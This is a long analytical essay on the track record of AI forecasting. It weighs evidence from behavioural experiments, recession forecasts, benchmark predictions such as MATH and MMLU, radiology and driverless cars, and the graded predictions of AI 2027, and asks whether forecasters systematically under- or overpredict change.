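The subjects adjusted for these differences, but not nearly enough. When switches were most common and colours most informative, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but they raised them by only 12. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, and most of all in this one. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and estimated that the subjects treated switches as about 1.7 times as likely as they really were when the rate was 2%, and half as likely when it was 20%. They call this tendency to pay attention to the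 signal but too little to the process that produces it *system neglect*.

Massey and Wu ran a second experiment to check that random error did not explain this result. They chose sequences for which the right answer after six draws was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. The 32 students tended to answer too high when shifts were rare and colours uninformative, and too low when shifts were common and colours clear.

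In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. They should have started predicting blue once the chance that the computer was using the blue urn passed 50%. They waited on average until that chance was 90% when shifts were most common and signals clearest, but predicted blue when it was only 11% when shifts were rarest and signals noisiest. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

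So people are more prone to underreact when shifts are common and signals clear, and more prone to overreact when shifts are rare and signals noisy. Whether they underreacted or overreacted overall depended on the task. Practice helped a little at first, but the neglect persisted through all 18 rounds of the first experiment, even though subjects learned after each round whether and when the shift had happened.

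Whether this supports the critics depends on which of the two settings AI resembles. A computer-checked proof is about as clear as a signal can be. A company's demonstration is much noisier, and so is a high benchmark score if the test questions might have been in the training data. The critics and their opponents disagree partly about how often real shifts occur in AI, so the experiment can't show which side is right. If shifts are rare, the experiment gives us reason to expect overreaction to AI news.

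Traders may have overreacted soon after the Riemann proof. The price on a real-money market implied a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, before 2028. Within about a week, the implied chance was above 50%. For traders who began at 5%, that rise is justified only if the week's news was at least nineteen times as likely with a solution coming as without one. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he also thinks the 5% had been too low.

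Todd describes a slower revision of his own. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. But a forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely should forecast a midpoint, and Todd had corrected the error by the end of the year. He revised too slowly only if the evidence in early 2025 already favoured the faster trend.

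### Economists and recessions

The best-measured parallel outside politics is economists' record of forecasting recessions. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts of economic growth for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In April of the year before each recession, the average private-sector forecast showed a fall in only 5 of those 153 cases. By October of the recession year, it showed a fall in 118. The April forecasts also included eight recessions that did not happen, for a total of 13.

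Forecasters at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, missing 147 of the 153 downturns in April of the year before. In a separate count that includes very small economies such as Nauru, the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they came (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

Five out of 153 doesn't prove bias, because these economists gave a single growth figure and no probability. Suppose an economist sees an 88% chance of 3.5% growth and a 12% chance of a 2.5% fall. Average growth is then about 2.8%. An economist who publishes that average every year will miss every recession, even if the probabilities are exactly right.

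The economists' revisions are better evidence. In 134 of the 153 cases, they cut their forecasts between April and October of the year before the recession, so they had noticed that something was wrong. Yet they missed 139 recessions in October, down only from 148 in April, and their average forecast was still 4.8 percentage points too high.

An and colleagues found that economists revised their forecasts slowly in ordinary years as well as in years that ended in recession. The ordinary years are stronger evidence, because bad news usually keeps arriving in a year that ends in recession, and even an ideal forecaster would cut the forecast repeatedly. Economists who use all the evidence at once should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to cut the forecast next month, they should cut it now.

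Economists also underestimated booms. In years of unusually strong growth, their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low by December of that year. They stayed too close to normal growth whichever way the economy was moving, so a reluctance to predict bad news can't alone explain their errors. An and colleagues think the pattern points more to a lack of information or good models than to a fear of looking foolish.

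The parallel with AI is imperfect. Economists have long records of recessions and still revise their forecasts too slowly, so lack of precedent can't be the whole reason for slow revision. But economic growth normally returns to its average, which makes some reluctance to revise sensible, whereas AI capabilities have no average level to return to.

### Medians that hide a minority

A published median may not reflect the forecasters who expect sudden change. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize type was about 2054. The median would be the same whether the earlier half of the answers clustered around 2050 or included many people who said 2027.

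The same is true of probabilities. If 60 forecasters give an event a 2% chance and 40 give it a 40% chance, the median is 2% and the mean is about 17%. A government that reads only the median won't learn that two-fifths of the group put the chance at 40%. The mean would reflect their view, but a single forecaster can pull it upward with an extreme answer. Organisers could instead keep the median and publish the spread next to it.

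Old forecasts can make a median lag as well. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the platform's users probably expected the Riemann proof somewhat sooner than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. If 100 forecasters all say 2045, and 40 of them move to 2028 on the day they see new evidence while the rest never log in again, an unweighted median stays at 2045. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Where the problem remains, the displayed median lags even though every active forecaster updated quickly, and a critic could mistake that lag for a bias in how people think.

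### Most questions resolve "no"

The main objection is that favoring the status quo wins tournaments because the status quo usually holds. Dubrawski, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a rough count by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, that about 30% of the platform's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes". Someone who knew nothing about the subjects but answered 30% to every question would expect a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

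"No" doesn't always mean "no change", since a question about whether a government will survive the year resolves "yes" if nothing happens. But other evidence points the same way. Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to change, and individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the no-change forecast. If superforecasters became less cautious about predicting change, they might do better on a few questions but worse on most.

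The critics can reply that a rule which is right on average can still fail in one unusual field. In Aguirre's count, for example, 54% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolved "yes" between 1 March and 10 July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who kept answering 30%, a habit that had helped in ordinary years, would have had a Brier score of about 0.31 over those months, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

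Nardo offers a small piece of evidence on whether AI is that sort of field by reviewing *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo expected large changes in technology, politics and culture. Most of his technical forecasts held up, including the progression from chatbots to AI agents, but the internet did not split into separate ideological networks, and AI propaganda did not surge as much as he feared. His willingness to expect change helped his forecasts about capabilities but hurt those about politics. One essay can't establish a rule, but this is the result we should see if the right amount of caution differs between fields.

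Metaculus has defended its own record on AI. In an early analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's Brier score was 0.207. The platform's staff calculated that a perfectly calibrated community would have done worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, so the score was no reason to call the forecasts miscalibrated. But it also doesn't show that forecasters avoided leaning on the status quo. If 30% of those questions resolved "yes", as on the platform as a whole, someone who always answered 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community.

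### What should happen if the critics are right

Only the critics' view implies that forecasters will underestimate the chance of a sharp break from the trend even when they have the trend right. We could test this by collecting every question on which forecasters who had the trend right gave a probability for a sharp break, upward or downward, and checking whether breaks happened more often than they predicted.

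A sudden slowdown would be another good test. Forecasters who lean on the status quo should be late to notice it, as the economists were with both recessions and booms. But those who habitually underestimate the speed of AI would be more accurate than usual, because their forecasts were already low.

If the status-quo view is right, the error should also depend on where forecasters learned their habits. Superforecasters trained on geopolitics should underestimate change in other fast-moving fields as well as AI, and people who built their records in those fields should underestimate it less. Superforecasters don't underestimate change everywhere, however. On the climate questions from 2022, they expected too much change in hydrogen and carbon capture.

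## The view that forecasters misjudge speed, not sudden change

Other critics think that AI improves along fast but regular curves and that forecasters mostly misjudge the speed.

### Christiano's case for continuous progress

The best-known argument for continuous progress comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

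Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Because many companies compete to make such systems, few huge improvements remain for one team to find. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano also argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress in the near term, because AI would have large effects for years before the most powerful systems arrived. He isn't certain, and in a later discussion he gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

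Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Someone who expected this to take twelve years would be badly wrong about the speed of progress, even though there was no sudden jump.

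Christiano's claim is about how AI develops. Nobody can test it yet, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. In 2026, Todd and Nardo both made the separate claim that forecasters misread the curves.

### Exponential growth bias

*Exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor, could explain why people underestimate how fast a steep curve will rise. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and asked them to continue them.

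Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise what people did. They used the right kind of rule, multiplying by the same factor at each step, but the factor was much too small. If the true factor is e^b, people multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or a little more and β was typically below 0.2. For the series above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 instead of 2.72. Four steps past 148 that person reaches about 330, while the series reaches about 8,100.

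Showing people more numbers from the same series made their answers worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students in Leiden the same rise from 3 to 148, as either three, five or seven numbers. For this series, the equation they fitted to the students' answers gives about 780 for those who saw three numbers, 440 for five and 320 for seven. They suspect that people judge growth from the first few gaps between neighbouring numbers, which get smaller when more numbers fill the same range.

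Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a seminal and still widely cited study in this field "seriously flawed", so the later experiments matter. Many of them used the Covid-19 pandemic. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many infections there would be if cases grew by 26% a day. The median answer was 15,000, and the correct answer was 999,253. When they described nearly the same growth as doubling every three days, the median answer rose to 256,000, which was much closer but still far too low. When growth was slower, doubling every eight days, the median answer was 15,000, close to the correct answer of 13,105.

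In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by about 46%. People judge linear trends much better. The 521 participants in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) extended them precisely and with little bias.

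An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which should make growth easier to predict. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the true values. However, *Is my visualization better than yours* reports that people underestimated growth on a linear scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. AI researchers often plot progress on logarithmic charts, so their readers could err in either direction.

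These findings may not apply to serious AI forecasters. The students in Leiden had 20 seconds per problem, while a forecaster can multiply with a spreadsheet instead of relying on intuition. People may also expect growth to slow because growth in the real world usually does. Still, knowing about the bias isn't enough to remove it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier experiment by Schonger and Sele, most subjects were aware of the bias and showed it anyway.

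### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because most are capped at 100%. A score that goes from 5% to 12% in a year has grown by a factor of 2.4. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 69%, and a third would bring it to an impossible 166%. Progress on these tests often follows an S-shaped curve instead, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near the top.

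A common way to handle this is to extrapolate the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 5% to 12% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, from 0.053 to 0.136. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, the odds grow by that factor every year.

| Year | Straight line through the first two scores | Steady rise in log-odds |
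|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | 26% | 48% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% |
| 6 | 40% | 86% |

If the S-curve is right, the straight-line forecast for the fourth year will be 22 points too low, at 26% instead of 48%. The difference would feel like a jump to someone who trusted that forecast, even though nothing sudden had happened.

The forecasts aren't always too low, though. Suppose the forecaster redraws the line each year through the latest two scores. The forecast is 7 points too low in year three, 8 points too low in year four, and almost right in year five. In year six it is 93%, which is 7 points too high. So misreading an S-curve explains underestimates early in a benchmark's life, but it produces overestimates when scores are near the top.

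### The forecasts Steinhardt commissioned

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The most important benchmarks were MATH, which has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to professional level. Between 60 and 70 people gave full probability distributions on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

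| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see two or more results outside their 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. But both misses involved language models, so they are weaker evidence than two independent misses would be. Forecasters were also too optimistic about the altered images.

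Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score using software without that limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH too aggressive, because they put the score above 50% by 2025.

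The MATH result fits this view badly, although people often cite it as a case of forecasters misjudging speed. The record stood at about 7% until the last day of the forecasting period, when Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva reached in a single step a score that forecasters had expected about three years later, which looks like a jump. No one could have predicted it from the trend in MATH scores, because the benchmark was too new to have one.

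A defender of continuous progress can reply that the step combined several smaller ones. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, Steinhardt lists what went into Minerva. Google trained an existing model further on technical writing and had it write out its reasoning. Taking the model's most common answer across many attempts added almost 17 points, and using the largest version instead of a smaller one added 7. A forecaster who followed these techniques separately might have expected their gains to add up. Forecasters also had a precedent in LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. But that precedent is a reason to assign probability to a wider range of outcomes rather than to predict a faster steady trend.

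### Whether the errors shrank

If forecasters only misjudge speed, plain trend extrapolation should beat them, and their errors should shrink once they have seen the trend. In the 2022 tournament, group medians showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation, which fits the first prediction. The second round of Steinhardt's forecasts gives a small test of both predictions, because he wrote down his extrapolations a year before the results.

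| Forecast made in July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 85.1% | 82% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

(The straight line for MMLU adds twelve months at Steinhardt's estimate of 1.2 points a month to the 2022 record.)

On MMLU, the straight-line forecast did as well as Steinhardt's and much better than Hypermind's. On MATH, it was the worst of the three, 15.5 points too high. Steinhardt did better there because he expected progress to slow. On other benchmarks, a huge early gain had usually been followed by slower progress, so he guessed that MATH would improve about 60% as fast as before. That gave 71%, which he raised slightly after averaging in other considerations and looking at the Metaculus median of 74%.

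The errors shrank for some forecasters but not for others. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) judges both Metaculus's forecasts and his own to be well calibrated, with Metaculus slightly ahead, though he notes that this is a sample of two. Hypermind's error on MATH fell from about 38 points to under 6, but its error on MMLU grew from about 10 points to 14. Steinhardt had said in advance that Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

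Hypermind's forecasters had seen the trend, so a lack of information about speed can't fully explain that second miss. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, suspected that the platform lowered less informed people's forecasts by displaying the current score. If so, those people were anchoring on the status quo.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' first forecasts for the MATH benchmark in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, because they had not predicted Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the tournament's final stage, only after Minerva came out, and Steinhardt still thought the new forecasts were too low.

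### Solar power

Solar power shows that people can underestimate a trend for years even when it has no sudden jumps. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%.

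Later editions started from the new, higher capacity, but for years they projected roughly flat annual installations while actual installations kept rising. The agency presents these numbers as scenarios that assume particular government policies, so part of the error may come from those assumptions. Even so, it is hard to attribute the same error year after year to bad luck or to ignorance of a trend that anyone could plot.

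The case also shows that misjudging speed can be hard to distinguish from leaning on the status quo. A forecast that the world will install as many panels next year as this year is a no-change forecast of installations and a straight-line forecast of total capacity. Whether the agency expected no change or change at the wrong speed therefore depends on which quantity we plot. The same is true of an AI forecaster who expects benchmark scores to rise six points every year while the yearly gains are growing.

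### Curves drawn after the fact

Someone who already knows the results can nearly always find a smooth curve that passes close to them, then claim that forecasters should have predicted them. For example, the MATH scores were 6.9% in March 2021, 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% in June 2023. A smooth S-curve passes exactly through all three if its ceiling is set to about 73%.

But that curve puts the score at about 50% on 29 June 2022, when the real record was about 7%. The jump is hidden because the curve rises gently through months in which the record did not change. The curve also fails as a forecast. By August 2023 GPT-4 had scored 84.3% using a tool for running programs, well above the supposed ceiling, though readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether a result obtained that way should count.

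The best reply is to choose the measure and the curve before the results come in, but the choice still matters a great deal. In July 2022, someone "taking the trend seriously" in MATH scores could have defended a forecast of 71% by assuming the usual slowdown, 85% by drawing a straight line, or 88% by extending the log-odds. The first would have been very close, and the other two more than 15 points too high.

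## The view that forecasters overpredict change as often as they underpredict it

Many AI forecasts have been too high. Some of the field's founders expected human-level machines well before 2000, and later predictions about radiologists, cars and office work have also missed their deadlines. If overestimates like these are as common as underestimates, forecasters have no general bias to correct. People who think forecasters rely too heavily on the status quo and people who think they misjudge fast growth would then both be wrong that AI forecasts are usually too low.

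### Predictions from AI's first decades

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1960 Simon said that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years.

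Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original sources of old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and concluded that people often exaggerate how much hype they contain. For example, in the same passage as his 1960 claim, Simon said that humans would keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face service. The most extreme prediction of the period may not be real. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

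Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. About three-fifths therefore predicted them too early, but nearly three-quarters expected them to take more than 20 years.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, however, thought forecasters usually underpredicted change. In 1963 he wrote that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, so that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative".

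### What the reviews could measure

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each one to a single date, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered at similar distances. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

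Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala both accept. They had misread a column recording how each person reached the prediction as showing whether that person was an expert, so I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted people correctly, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

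The forecasters in these collections aren't typical either. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in one version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

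Even with better sampling, the only failures these reviews could have found were predictions whose dates were too early, because human-level AI had not arrived when the reviews were published. Suppose two forecasts made in 1965 predicted human-level AI in 1990 and 2090, and the true date is 2040. Both are wrong by 50 years, but a reviewer in 2012 would count only the first as a failure. The reviews show that overprediction happens, but they can't show whether it is more or less common than underprediction.

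### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added, "It might be 10 years" (The New Republic, 2024).

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the ten years since the prediction, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

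The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Job numbers are evidence against the advice but reveal little about whether the prediction was right, and Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. But AI has taken over only part of that task. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

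AI that could do all the image reading would have significantly reduced the need for radiologists, but it would not have ended the profession either. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's working time. If AI eliminated that work, and the other work grew in line with the number of cases, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many cases. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would then need 1.25/1.5, or 83%, of the radiologists they had in 2018.

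Self-driving cars have followed a similar course. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none at the end of that year, and when it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. But Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Forecasters in 2019 were right if they expected cars to drive themselves somewhere soon, but years too early if they expected a million of them.

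New technology can add work before it saves any. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity recalls that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary cars. He thinks AI in healthcare is closer to that stage than to today's driverless taxis.

### Dated claims by company leaders

Three leaders of AI companies made well-known predictions that came due in 2025.

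| Speaker | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | Three to six months later |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed. Musk's failed. Altman's is harder to grade, because a claim that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong and because some agents did much better than others. General-purpose assistants that order food or book trips struggled to find users, but by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His prediction was false for the world's programmers in September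 2025, but the next month he said it had come true inside Anthropic.

By September 2026, the ledger listed five of its 11 forecasts as settled: one hit and four misses. The hit was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Hinton's claim about radiologists was among the misses. However, the site is meant to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", so the success rate of one in five applies to loud predictions, not to forecasts in general.

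### How "AI 2027" did in 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario contains dozens of specific predictions, so two of its writers were able to grade it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of each numerical prediction, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. Their averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, which they summarise as about 65%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

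| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Another measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures it on coding tasks. At an 80% success rate, time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's underlying model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as a curve that the scenario's writers mistakenly published on a graph.

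Lifland and Kokotajlo use the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario has the takeoff starting in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff starts in December 2027. The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. Those 33 months become 51, which moves it to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power to slow, so their adjusted dates were slightly later.

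A pace of 65% doesn't mean the writers' forecasts were too high. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". If he thought there was an 80% chance that events would move more slowly, he should have expected a slower 2025.

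*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that also forecast human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The essay wrongly expected open-source models to fade, an error that had little to do with the speed of AI progress.

### Dates that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines the dates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) with the shift of about 18 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

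| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because of corrections to their model and partly because of a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. In April 2026, both men moved their forecasts earlier because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. They had estimated that horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

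Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in November, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. On this measure the scenario now looked too slow, though in February it had looked too fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

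Not everyone agrees with the new dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

We would expect these reversals from people who err in both directions, but the moves differed greatly in size. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, and during 2025 he pushed it later by only three to four years. Forecasts of a nearer date have less room to move, so comparing the expected wait is fairer. His wait shrank by a factor of about 11 between 2018 and 2022, then roughly doubled during 2025, from about two and a half years to five. He made errors in both directions, but he erred far more by expecting AI too late.

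Other forecasters changed their minds at the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked a group of prominent forecasters and found that only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. They were reacting to the same news, so these revisions aren't independent errors.

### Capability and use

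Radiology and driverless cars suggest that forecasters may underestimate how soon AI will be able to do a task but overestimate how soon people will widely use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why use could lag behind capability. Researchers can invent a method in a year, but companies then have to build products from it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, which did little for factories until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

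Forecasters will overpredict change if they skip the steps between AI matching experts and AI replacing them. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of matching radiologists by some date. Before hospitals could replace their radiologists, regulators would have to approve the system, insurers would have to pay for it and doctors would have to trust it. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of replacement is 0.8 × 0.7³, or about 27%. Some steps may have less than a 70% chance. In the United States, for example, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

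The 2025 results don't fit this division, though. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a measure of capability, and slightly underestimated revenue, a measure of use. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed made the same errors. They expected a score of 88% on that benchmark, when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion.

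"Use" can mean paying for AI, saving time with it or replacing workers with it, and these change at different speeds. Customers can start paying for a tool in an afternoon, but that doesn't show that it saves them time. The evidence on time saved is mixed. METR's trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers down, whereas Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, at the median, that AI doubled their coding speed. Staff at an AI company may overrate its product, but they were also using newer models. Replacing workers takes longer still, and forecasters have overpredicted it more clearly than they have overpredicted spending.

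### How people choose their examples

An obvious objection is that bold public claims aren't calibrated forecasts. Musk, Altman and Amodei gave no probabilities, and all three run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Independent forecasters often disagreed with such claims at the time. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. If the prediction fails, that will count against Anthropic and in favour of the forecaster who doubted it.

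Famous failures, like famous revolutions, are a selected sample. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was wrong. Wider searches have not helped much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them, because most were vague, hard to check or missing probabilities. His colleague Holden Karnofsky likewise wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the record of futurists is hard to judge.

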